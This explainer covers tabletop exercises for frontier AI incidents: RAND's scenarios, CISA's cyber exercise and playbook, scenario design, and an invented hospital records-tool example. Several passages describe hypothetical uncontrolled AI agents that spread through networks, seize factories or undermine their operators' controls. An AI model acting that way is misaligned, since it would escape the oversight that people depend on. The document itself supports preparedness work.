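# Tabletop exercises for frontier AI incidents

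## What a tabletop exercise for AI incidents is

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants respond to a fictional crisis without operating real systems. In one scenario from RAND, an American policy research organisation, someone has used an AI model to create a new virus, which escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Several governments and other groups start racing to acquire similar weapons, and participants have to work out what the United States should do. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of this exercise with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. The participants' advice depended on how they judged a few open questions, such as whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the groups that might misuse them.

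Since 2024, governments, research institutes and AI companies have used tabletop exercises to rehearse incidents involving frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm through failure, misuse, theft or loss of control. A facilitator presents the scenario, leads the discussion and presses participants for decisions. Each turn consists of a briefing, a discussion and a decision, after which the scenario moves on and usually gets worse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a small exercise that takes two hours and involves 10 to 16 people, none of whom needs to prepare.

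### Neighbouring kinds of exercise

RAND has called its AI sessions both "exercises" and "games", and others use the terms just as loosely. The distinctions are still worth keeping because participants can learn different things from different formats.

In a typical tabletop exercise, everyone is on the same side and the crisis follows a script. In a wargame with opposing sides, what happens to each team depends on what the others do. This makes such a wargame a good way to learn how an adversary might reply, but it also means that no two games run alike. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993, *"The Day After..." Study*) considered a two-sided game for their research on nuclear proliferation but rejected it because they wanted to compare different groups' decisions, which they could not do if each group ended up in a different crisis. They also expected that running the games would distract them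 from watching the players.

In a drill, people repeat a fixed procedure, such as evacuating a building or cutting off a stolen account, until they can do it quickly and without mistakes. They don't have to decide whether the procedure is the right response. In a live exercise, staff operate real systems or working copies of them, so they can discover, for example, that a backup server fails to start. A tabletop exercise can only show that everyone assumed the server would start.

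The scenario in a tabletop exercise, unlike a written forecast, includes no estimate of what will happen or how likely it is. Girven, one of the RAND researchers behind the virus scenario, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The scenario has to be plausible enough that a sensible official would want a response ready, but the exercise may be useful even if the scenario never happens.

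### Four kinds of incident

Misuse is the case in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, as in the virus scenario.

Model theft means that an outsider takes a model's weights, the numbers that are learned in training and make up the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the US federal government's readiness through three written scenarios, including one in which a foreign actor steals the weights of a powerful system. A thief with a copy can run it out of the developer's reach, so most of the useful decisions come before the theft. Wasil and colleagues therefore want protection for the weights in place before developers build sufficiently capable systems.

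Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The published example is RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which uncontrolled AI agents turn out to be behind a huge cyberattack. Experts disagree about what the term covers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that some, including the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, require that there be no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply this. They propose three degrees instead. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can still contain at a cost, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent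 outcomes such as human extinction. The middle degree is the natural choice for an exercise, because participants would have little to argue about in an easily contained event and no decisions left to make after an irreversible one.

Another kind of incident is unexpected harm in ordinary use, where a system does damage without an attack, a theft or any hostile aim of its own. For example, an electricity company might let an AI agent balance the load on its network, and the agent might misread a faulty sensor and cut the power to a hospital. Stix and colleagues describe a similar category, "pure malfunctions", which are failures that do not arise from an AI system pursuing the wrong goals. They argue that such failures might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, because it is hard to guarantee in advance that a malfunction won't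 happen. This seems to be the least rehearsed of the four kinds, at least in published exercises, even though a company's incident staff might expect to meet it first.

These kinds of incident are defined by their causes, which responders may not know. A power cut caused by a malfunction could look much like one caused by an attack, and the exercise designer can choose how long to leave participants unsure which it is.

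### From Cold War games to AI scenarios

The method comes from RAND's work on nuclear crises. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history that draws on RAND's archives, describes rival Cold War simulations built by two RAND divisions in the mid-1950s. The mathematicians reduced international politics to quantities that game theory could handle, and their players used nuclear weapons several times. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied them both. The social scientists let players argue freely within a realistic political situation, and those players never used nuclear weapons. Reflecting on the social scientists' game afterwards, W.P. Davison wrote of a "sense of crushing responsibility" and noticed that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious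 as the leaders they had criticised.

According to the history, the players showed restraint because realism engaged their emotions, and with them their moral intuitions. That may well be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because the two games also had different rules and came from different intellectual camps, and either difference could have produced the restraint. It is fairly safe to conclude that a game's design shapes the decisions people make in it. In every exercise since, the decisions are therefore evidence about the design as well as about the people.

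The social scientists' version was the one that spread, to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the State Department and beyond. *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959), a paper for the US Army War College, reported that the idea of grown men playing such games still raised eyebrows. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964), a RAND study, examined how well the games matched reality. It compared the number and quality of decisions in three crisis games with those in real crises, and looked at whether violence escalated in the same way.

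The "Day After" exercises date from the end of the Cold War. Millot and colleagues ran four series for the US Air Force, on the break-up of Soviet control over nuclear weapons and on crises in the Middle East, Korea and South Asia. Well over 200 people took part. Groups of six to 12 acted as advisers to the president and wrote a decision memo at the end of each step. They began with "the Day Of", when something changed in the nuclear balance, and went on to "the Day After", when somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Then the scenario moved back months or years to "the Day Before", and participants considered which policies would have made the crisis less likely or less damaging. Because of this last step, now usually called backcasting, the exercise produces proposals for the present as well as testing how people handle a crisis.

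RAND soon applied the method to computer incidents. In *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) describe an exercise, run three times, about a crisis in the year 2000 in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia while information systems fail in the United States and elsewhere. They concluded that officials would have great trouble telling an attack from an accident, a system failure or a hacker's prank, and AI incidents pose the same difficulty. They also observed that participants took the threat more seriously the longer they learned about it and debated it. The participants may have come to understand the threat better, but a few hours inside a vivid scenario may also raise anyone's estimate of a danger, whether or not it is real.

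AI exercises followed within three decades. In December 2023, RAND started an initiative on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which on one common definition is a hypothetical AI system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, held an AI exercise with companies in June 2024. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office spent a full day on possible futures for AI and security. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports the preliminary findings. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), by Predd, Chessen and Smith, was RAND's first published after-action report, a written account of what participants decided and where they struggled. RAND now says on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page that it has run hundreds of these simulations.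 Smith and colleagues credit the Day After method as their inspiration and refer readers to chapter 12 of RAND's 2003 volume *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking* for a fuller account.

### Training, testing and exploring

Organisers run tabletop exercises to train people, to test an existing plan, or to explore a problem for which no plan exists. Goldhamer and Speier, who worked in RAND's social science division, drew a similar distinction in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959). They valued games for education, for trying out a strategy before it is tried in real life, and for pointing to problems that need research.

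The measure of success depends on the exercise's aim. A training exercise succeeds if participants can do something afterwards that they could not do before, even if they reach no new conclusions. A test of a plan succeeds if it exposes a serious fault, and one that goes smoothly may only have been too easy. Rear Admiral Fadhil Abdul Rahman of the Malaysian armed forces made this point when he opened ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia's security sector* (2026), saying that people rehearse for an ideal world if the script is too comfortable.

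The Malaysian exercise also shows that test results can be hard to interpret. Officials, regulators and business representatives faced four fictional weeks of AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation, and mostly responded as separate agencies, with little attempt to coordinate. The organisers worried that the agencies might lack relationships or protocols for working together. But they acknowledged that participants may just have kept to their assigned roles, even though facilitators had told them that coordination was welcome. These two explanations call for different remedies. A written procedure for joint action would have made the results less ambiguous, because the organisers could have seen whether participants followed it.

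Exploratory exercises have no such standard to be judged against, because nobody knows the right answer. Smith and colleagues argue that games suit problems like this, where even the important factors and the relations between them are unclear. From each session they collect the issues that decided participants' judgments, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the playbooks participants thought somebody should write, which are advance plans for who does what in a given kind of incident. An exploratory exercise succeeds if it turns up something useful on that list that the organisers didn't already know. It can't show that anyone is ready, and the votes in the room are weak evidence of what a government would do. Millot and colleagues, who picked their participants deliberately, claimed no statistical weight for their findings and said only that they believed they had found the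 main schools of thought in Washington.

Organisers cause problems when they run an exercise for one purpose and report it as another. Experts who spend two hours exploring an AI crisis may feel better prepared afterwards, and their employers may record the session as a passed test, even though it didn't test any plan.

### Why AI incidents might need rehearsal

Many fields, including counter-terrorism and pandemic response, prepare for emergencies without knowing when they will happen or what form they will take. Wasil and colleagues want to treat AI the same way. Their argument relies on several assumptions about future systems, for example that AI could speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. They concede that if all of these assumptions are false, some of their scenarios become considerably less likely. This weakens the case for rehearsal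 less than it might seem to, because a stolen or malfunctioning model can do harm without having any goals of its own.

Smith and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a policy perspective. They argue that the effects of AGI could be very large but nobody can predict what form they will take, so the US government is unlikely to manage them mainly through rules made in advance. Policy will more probably develop through crises, and officials can prepare for those crises. The argument is weak where it moves from "we can't foresee everything" to "we will mostly react", because some precautions, such as guarding a model's weights, make sense under almost any forecast. Rehearsing for crises would not justify delaying those precautions.

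Three features of AI make the problem worse than in older kinds of emergency. The first is that much of the expertise is in private companies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small number of private laboratories do most of the development, while facing threats from foreign states that no company can handle alone. So the people who understand a failing system and the people with the authority to declare an emergency work in different organisations, and they may never have met. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, some employees at the fictional company see the danger coming but don't know whom in government to call. The remedies they propose include regular interviews with developers' staff and a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency.

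Events may also move faster than institutions. ISIS Malaysia contrasts attacks that can cascade within hours with coordination between agencies, which typically takes days or weeks. These figures are the organisers' cautiously worded judgment, not a measurement. The organisers add that better communication alone may not close a gap of that size, which seems right whatever the exact figures. People who have agreed beforehand who may act, and on what evidence, can act without meeting first.

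Settled plans are also missing. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues pointed out that the US *National Preparedness Report* did not mention AI-related risk, and they called for formal plans for specific scenarios, with agreed triggers and regular drills. California's Senate Bill 53 has since introduced some duties. As Stix and colleagues describe it, the bill counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. These duties apply to each company separately and fall short of a joint plan for companies and agencies. When Gekker and colleagues had more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society rank what AI security needs, incident response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for firms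 that sell AI security services, and that staff of one of those firms helped to design the interviews and the workshop. However, the recommendations it lists as good for business concern things like red-teaming, auditing and the oversight of AI agents, not playbooks, which makes this ranking somewhat easier to trust.

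## How a scenario is dated, staged and built around a dilemma

A scenario writer first has to decide what they want to learn from the exercise. For the Robot Insurgency scenario, Smith and colleagues wanted to know how the US government should prepare for large cyberattacks in which AI agents serve a state or act on their own. They put both possibilities into one story because an AI system that had escaped human control would, at least at first, have to act through computer networks. Participants therefore start without knowing whether people or AI agents are behind the attack.

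The objective also helps the writer decide what to leave out. If the exercise is about who may order a shutdown, participants don't need a detailed account of how the attackers got in, and engineers given one may spend the whole session discussing it.

RAND also requires each of its AI scenarios to be both an acute crisis and a step towards a world that AI has transformed. In the Two Moonshots scenario, as Girven describes it, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have AGI already and asks Washington for immediate support. Either event would be enough to discuss in one meeting, but together they are harder to deal with, because the Chinese programme makes it tempting to help the company before anyone has checked its claim.

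### The date and the world around it

RAND sets its exercises 12 to 18 months in the future. Smith and colleagues chose a near date because AI is improving quickly and they wanted to explore what a crisis could look like soon. They tell participants to assume that technology and world politics have not changed much and that today's weak points remain. Anything the opening briefing doesn't mention stays as it is in the current year.

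A specific date gives participants a world they already know, with existing laws, the current office-holders, and only the staff and tools that the government has now. If the scenario is undated, a participant who is stuck can assume that a suitable law or agency will exist by then, and nobody can contradict them. Details such as an agency's staffing can change the right answer. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, although it was planning to hire more than 300 people. A participant who leaves a problem to CISA is therefore relying on a much smaller agency in a scenario set in 2026 than in one set in 2024.

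A drawback of this assumption is that AI advances while companies and governments stay the same. In 12 to 18 months, they would presumably do something about the weaknesses they know of. So when participants find that the government lacks some capability, they are comparing today's government with AI from 12 to 18 months in the future. That comparison is useful to an official deciding what to build, but it is a poor way to predict how bad the crisis would be.

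A scenario's dates can also become outdated, sometimes before the results are published. The first runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario took place in spring 2025, and its summary puts the attack in late 2025 or early 2026, which was probably less than a year away. When Smith and colleagues published their report on 22 October 2025, the fictional period had almost begun. Names go out of date too. The US Department of Defense had become the Department of War by then, and according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, under a more recent executive order, federal agencies must write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. A facilitator whose handout uses last year's names may lose a few minutes to corrections and some credibility.

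An outdated year is less of a problem for an exercise than for a forecast. AI 2027, a fictional account of AI development told period by period, now explains that 2027 was only the single most likely year when it was published, that its authors' median estimates were somewhat later, and that readers should look at their newer forecasts. An exercise makes no such prediction, so its organisers can set the crisis a year later, but they then have to recheck every law, office and capability in the story against the new date.

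### Starting facts

The starting facts are what everyone in the room knows when the discussion begins. They should be few, because participants have to remember them for two hours, and they should hold up when someone challenges them.

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind AI 2027), recommends testing a scenario with "what if?" questions that expose optimistic assumptions, such as what happens if a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator. It also recommends checking whether the scenario's world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. The group proposes these checks for policy ideas, but they suit exercises equally well. If any sensible company would have withdrawn a faulty product the day before the story starts, the writer needs a reason why this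 company didn't, or participants will argue about the premise.

Trial runs reveal other faults. AI 2027 was first drafted one period at a time through to an ending, then scrapped and rewritten the same way. The final version drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Few organisers of a two-hour exercise can do this much testing, but a single rehearsal with colleagues will probably catch the worst problems.

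Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the suggested responses between runs to sharpen the discussion. This is reasonable in an exploratory exercise, but it weakens comparisons between the four groups. RAND's earlier researchers preferred a fixed script to avoid this problem.

### Injects, withheld facts and decisions

After the opening, the facilitator gives participants new information at set points, in pieces called injects. A good inject changes what participants have to decide. A bulletin that only reports a worsening situation may add pressure, but the group will keep discussing the same options.

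Injects are hard to time in cyber scenarios because real attacks may move faster than any committee can decide. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by Elastic, another security firm, in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Both firms sell security products and have an interest in alarming figures, but even if the true gap between attack and decision were several times smaller, an hour's discussion would come too late.

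Participants who are given an hour to debate such an attack are rehearsing a decision that nobody will get to make. It would be more useful for them to name the people authorised to contain it, as CISA urged organisations to do in its alert of 30 November 2026. Slower decisions can be spread over a longer period. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a week passes between turns, which suits a meeting of the president's senior advisers.

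The writer also has to choose which facts to withhold. In RAND's first turn, participants don't learn who launched the attack. This matters because their preferred responses conflict, since they could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. A fact is worth withholding only if knowing it would change the decision. If participants would cut off the same data centre whether the attacker was a state or a criminal gang, hiding the attacker's identity adds atmosphere but doesn't affect that decision.

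The scenario should also give a believable reason why nobody has the fact yet, or participants will feel that the facilitator is hiding it from them. The Two Moonshots scenario has a good one. Washington doesn't know whether the company has AGI because only the company can easily check, and the company wants something from Washington. Girven reports that participants across six runs kept coming back to the need for credible technical verification.

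A dilemma is a choice in which every option has a serious drawback and the facts that would settle it are missing. It needs a decision point, a time by which the group must choose. Without one, careful people will ask for more information, which is often right in real life but ruins the exercise. In RAND's exercises, participants discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, then recommend one to the president. A prepared list makes it easier to compare groups but may keep them from thinking of other options.

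Smith and colleagues plan to vary the scenario in later runs. Some participants may get the ability to identify an attacker quickly, or a scenario in which the government has invested in protecting infrastructure. Others may get a finished playbook to criticise. These variations could show which capabilities matter. Participants in the first runs badly wanted to be able to identify the attacker, but if groups with that ability still make the same choices, it may be less useful than they thought. Testing this would require more than a handful of otherwise similar sessions, because a group's choices also depend on who is in it.

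### Why there are two turns

RAND's current exercises are a shortened form of the Day After method. In the first turn of the Robot Insurgency scenario, an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. The second turn is set a week later. AI agents that nobody controls turn out to be responsible. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

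The second turn makes the problem worse and also changes it. A group that spent the first turn planning how to deter China may now need China's help to lock down networks. At the end, the facilitator asks participants to review their first recommendations. They can see which decisions ruled out options they now want, and which would have been right no matter who was responsible.

The whole exercise takes two hours, which is why RAND can repeat it so often. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time, or about 13 people per two-hour run. Backcasting is optional in this short version, and a group that skips it may remember the crisis vividly but have few ideas about what to do when they return to work.

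When participants look back on their decisions, they tend to judge them by how things turned out. But someone who suspected China in the first turn may have reasoned well from poor evidence. A facilitator can counter this tendency by first asking what the evidence supported at the time, then what the group would now do differently.

The fixed script also keeps a group from learning whether its plan would have worked, because the agents spread during the intervening week no matter what participants decided in the first turn. People who have played before know that the obvious explanation will probably be wrong, so the format works best with newcomers. This fits RAND's preference for many different groups over repeated sessions with the same people.

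### CISA's scenario and playbook

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for a four-hour exercise at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA plans and works with companies, led the exercise. CISA named 13 participating companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Palantir and several small AI security firms. The FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense and Justice Departments and the office that oversees US intelligence also took part. The named participants included many organisations that build or protect AI systems, but no hospitals, power companies or similar users. CISA planned a second exercise that would include operators of critical infrastructure.

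In the scenario, hackers got past an AI defence agent that an organisation had customised for its own email system, according to Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024). The attack had several stages, and the exercise had three modules, which work much like turns. The general template in CISA's *Information Technology CTEP Situation Manual* (2025), which organisations can fill in for their own exercises, has two modules and extra discussion questions in an appendix. CISA published the scenario document for the AI exercise, and in *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) WaterISAC encouraged its water-sector members to consider reusing it. According to WaterISAC, each module in the document has its own injects, discussion questions and desired discussion outcomes.

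Writing down a module's desired outcomes in advance means the facilitator can notice when nobody has raised an intended question, such as when to call the FBI. But the facilitator may also steer the group towards those outcomes and then report them as what participants thought. Recording whether the group reached each outcome unprompted would make the results more believable.

Washington Technology reported that the organisers also kept some government participants out of part of the exercise. This could be a good way to stage an information-sharing problem, because the companies then have to decide what to tell people who don't know what has happened. In an ordinary exercise everyone hears the same briefing, so participants can easily forget that in a real incident somebody would have to tell the others.

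CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives: to explore opportunities for sharing information, examine how companies respond to an incident with several stages, find weaknesses in existing response plans, and assess what government, industry and international participants need in order to work together. These are mostly matters of coordination, and participants can discuss all of them without having to accept one harm to avoid another. The organisers therefore seem to have built the exercise around a gap in communication rather than a strict dilemma. That was a reasonable choice for an agency about to write a playbook on collaboration, but another organisation that borrows the scenario to practise hard choices will probably have to add some.

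*Thoughts*, a commentary by an AI security practitioner who supported the JCDC's AI work from early on, praises the exercise but argues that even its coordination problem is too vague, because "information sharing" covers too many different situations. A cloud provider, a security vendor and a government department hold different data and have different reasons to withhold it, and some of the companies in the room are each other's customers or competitors. Companies may be holding back because they think the risks of sharing outweigh the benefits, in which case a new channel won't help. The commentary also questions whether an AI security incident differs much from an ordinary one. A scenario writer can check this by replacing the AI with conventional software. If every discussion question would still make sense with an ordinary filter in the email system in CISA's story, participants would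 be rehearsing a conventional cyberattack.

The second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, came closer to testing a plan, because participants from AI companies and critical infrastructure worked with a draft of the playbook. By CISA's count, about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. The agency published the finished playbook in January 2025. One of its aims is to make clear what CISA may do with information that companies share, which addresses at least part of the worry about risk. CISA's page on the series offers only the scenario from the first exercise. It doesn't describe how the draft performed in the second, so outsiders can't tell what the test changed.

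Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, promised that the agency would update the playbook regularly, but no revised edition seems to have appeared. In September 2025, months after the playbook was published, the page on the exercises still described it as forthcoming. The JCDC had meanwhile lost most of its support staff. Cybersecurity Dive, citing three anonymous sources, reported that a contract expired on 25 July 2025. One of the sources said the number of contractors fell from more than 100 to 10. The staff losses may explain the lack of updates, although CISA has not stopped working on AI incidents.

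In October 2026 it joined the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices concern agents that undermine their operators' controls without being instructed to. They range from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting, and include confirming that an incident is contained before agents resume work. They cover a different kind of incident from the playbook, which remains the published plan for sharing information about attacks on AI systems. A company that plans to rely on the playbook should probably first check who will respond when it makes contact.

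### A constructed example: the hospital records tool

The following invented scenario concerns unexpected harm in ordinary use.

Participants play the managers of a group of hospitals that uses an AI tool to copy information from letters and test results into patients' records and pass on urgent referrals. The tool handles 30,000 records a day. On Monday 15 November 2027, a pharmacist finds two patients whose recorded doses don't match their letters. The developer confirms that the tool is corrupting records, but can only say that it affects between 0.1% and 2% of them, or 30 to 600 a day. If the hospitals switch the tool off for a day, 400 urgent referrals will be late. The managers have to decide whether to switch it off.

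If a corrupted record and a delayed referral are equally harmful, switching the tool off is better when it would corrupt more than 400 records that day. The break-even rate is 400 divided by 30,000, or about 1.3%. The developer's range includes this rate, so participants have to choose before they know which choice does less harm.

Participants may not agree that the harms are equal. If a delayed referral is *w* times as bad as a corrupted record, the break-even rate becomes *w* times 1.3%. As long as *w* is between 0.075 and 1.5, the break-even rate stays inside the range, and the right choice depends on the unknown true rate. Someone who thinks a delayed referral is twice as bad as a corrupted record should leave the tool running whatever the true rate is, and someone who thinks a corrupted record is 20 times as bad as a delayed referral should switch it off. The scenario's writer should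 check these limits before the exercise, because doctors and engineers may weigh the harms very differently, and a participant with a strong enough view faces no dilemma.

A participant who knows some statistics might object that the hospitals should clearly leave the tool on, even if a corrupted record is as bad as a delayed referral. If every error rate in the range is equally likely, the tool will corrupt an average of 315 records a day, which is fewer than the 400 referrals that would be delayed without it. The calculation is correct, but the briefing gives no reason to assume that the rates are equally likely, and turning the tool off becomes the better choice if a corrupted record is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a delayed referral. A facilitator can welcome the objection because it moves the discussion from guessing the error rate to judging how bad each harm is.

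The injects then follow a clock:

| Time in the story | Inject | What it does to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The pharmacist's discovery and the developer's estimate | Opens the choice between running the tool and switching it off |
| Monday, 10:00 | Clerks have checked 300 records at random and found three errors | Suggests a rate of 1%, but leaves the break-even rate well within the range of doubt |
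| Monday, 10:30 | A journalist asks whether patients are in danger | Forces participants to agree on a public statement before they know the rate |
| Monday, 11:00 | The managers' meeting has to end | Sets the deadline: on or off, and who gives the order |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | The developer finds that the errors began with an update three weeks earlier | Opens the second turn and changes the problem |

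The inject at 10:00 does not settle the tool's error rate, although it may seem to. Three errors in 300 records are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 2.9%, on the usual 95% standard, so the developer's upper limit of 2% remains possible. Participants can also work out the harm from waiting. If the tool works steadily around the clock, it handles 1,250 records an hour, so each hour of discussion adds between one and 25 corrupted records. They may reasonably decide that another hour of checking is worth that harm, but the deadline stops them from extending the checks all morning.

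On Tuesday the managers have a larger and different problem, which is to find the affected patients. If the error rate has been constant, three weeks of use have left between 630 and 12,600 corrupted records, and switching the tool off repairs none of them. A scripted second turn has to work whichever choice the group made on Monday, and this one does. It also shows the group that Monday's choice had a small effect, since running the tool for one more day adds only about a twentieth to the existing damage. If the group spent two hours of story time deciding whether to switch the tool off without asking when the errors began, it has found something to change in its procedures.

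Suppose the writer, wanting to make the hospitals look competent, adds a paper procedure that can process every urgent referral on time. Switching off the tool then delays no one, so every group will do it within minutes, and the rest of Monday's injects will have no decision to influence. Even an imperfect procedure can remove the dilemma. If it processes more than 370 of the 400 referrals on time, fewer than 30 are late, which is below the lowest number of records the tool could be corrupting. If late referrals and corrupted records are weighted equally, switching off is then the better choice at every corruption rate in the range.

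An experienced manager will ask about working on paper, so the writer should say at the start that the hospitals have a paper procedure, that it is slow, and that the 400 late referrals are those it can't reach in a day. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that CISA and four allied agencies have advised operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready in case AI becomes unavailable. A better procedure that left 200 referrals late would still be safe to include, because the break-even rate would fall to about 0.7% and remain within the developer's range.

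## How the exercise is played, judged and recorded

The same scenario can lead to very different discussions depending on who plays it. Smith and colleagues report that 50 people took part in four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario. All 11 participants in the fourth run were current or former government officials, including three principals (the senior officials who would attend such a meeting in real life). Of the 12 participants in the third run, nine were junior analysts and only one was a current or former official. If both groups gave the same advice, experience of government can't be the reason they agreed.

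RAND's team first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added agencies whose national security duties AGI might affect, and then asked invitees and its own experts for more names. The team mixed technical experts with officials who knew less about AI, as a real crisis meeting probably would. But recommendations tend to lead to people who already care about a subject, so the participants may have been readier than their colleagues to see AI as a danger. The participant list also includes no AI company staff. A subject-matter expert briefs the group and answers questions about the crisis, but nobody present can say what a developer would agree to do.

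### Playing an office

In these runs, participants acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. RAND asks for "light" role-play, in which participants represent the interests and responsibilities of an office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. Someone therefore has to speak for the Treasury even if everyone would rather discuss computer networks. Roles probably also make people more candid, because a civil servant can argue for a policy as Secretary of State without committing her own department to it. In other sessions, RAND assigns no roles and asks participants to draw on their own experience.

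Some evidence suggests that role-play improves people's predictions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on how well people predict decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did badly when they only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Their predictions were much more accurate when they took on the roles of the opposing parties and interacted with each other. This result doesn't carry over easily to RAND's exercises, where everyone plays on the American side. The participants may disagree as the Treasury and the State Department would, but they still have to imagine what China will do.

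Playing a role also changes how people read evidence. Avin and colleagues describe an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people given the same data made different forecasts depending on the role they had to play. This is partly an advantage in a crisis exercise, since real departments disagree in the same way. But if the participant playing the Secretary of War blames China for an attack, she may not believe it herself. At the end, a facilitator can ask everyone to step out of their roles and give their own view.

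Some roles are harder to play than others. Intelligence Rising is a role-play game in which states and companies compete to develop advanced AI. Avin and colleagues found that many of its players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but knew much less about the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the players, who were mostly American and European, felt more comfortable as Western leaders than as Chinese ones. Confidence was not clearly linked to accuracy, and even Americans were bad at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. A company that rehearses an incident will therefore get a more realistic regulator by inviting a former regulator than by giving the part to someone from its sales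 department.

Players also need to know how often they may choose unlikely actions. If everyone always does what their character would most likely do, the exercise leaves out the unlikely decisions that people sometimes make in real life. Avin and colleagues suggest that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks has a 10% chance of happening. Few people can judge such odds precisely, but the rule lets players try something unusual now and then.

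### When a group avoids deciding

RAND's facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. This gives the facilitator a reason within the story to interrupt a long discussion, because the president is waiting for a recommendation.

When a group puts off a decision by asking for more information, the facilitator can ask which answers would change the decision. If none would, the group may as well decide now. Otherwise, the notetaker should write down the missing fact, because an exploratory exercise is meant to find out which facts people need.

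When a group avoids a choice by recommending everything at once, the facilitator can ask which option they would keep if they could have only one. Intelligence Rising deals with this by limiting each team to two policy actions per turn, so a government that uses both to win an election has none left for AI safety.

Pointing out what will happen if nobody decides also helps. In the invented hospital exercise, managers who are still talking at 11:00 have in effect chosen to leave the records tool running, and the facilitator can ask which of them will take responsibility for that. A split is a good result too, and if the group remains divided, the facilitator can ask each office in turn for a recommendation and pass on the disagreement to the fictional president. Facilitators should avoid ending a deadlock by proposing their own solution, because a tired group may accept it and it will then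 appear in the notes as the group's idea.

### One decision under three kinds of adjudication

Adjudication is how an exercise determines the consequences of participants' decisions. For example, if AI agents are spreading out of control and the American participants ask China to help cut the agents off from computer networks, what happens next depends on the kind of adjudication.

In RAND's two-hour format, the request to China has no effect on what happens next, because the second turn follows a fixed script. Participants can still learn whether their idea looks sensible after the facts have changed, and analysts can compare groups. But nobody finds out whether China would agree, how long it would take to reply or what it would want in return. Participants might also take less care over their decisions once they notice that those decisions don't change the story. This hardly matters in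 a two-turn exercise, which is nearly over by then, but it would be a serious problem in one with six turns.

An expert umpire can decide whether the request succeeds. The AI Futures Project's exercise works in a similar way. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game for about a dozen people, including players in the roles of a US president and the president's chief of staff, with one man playing the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months of game time. Players chose actions to pursue their characters' goals, and a facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided the simulation.

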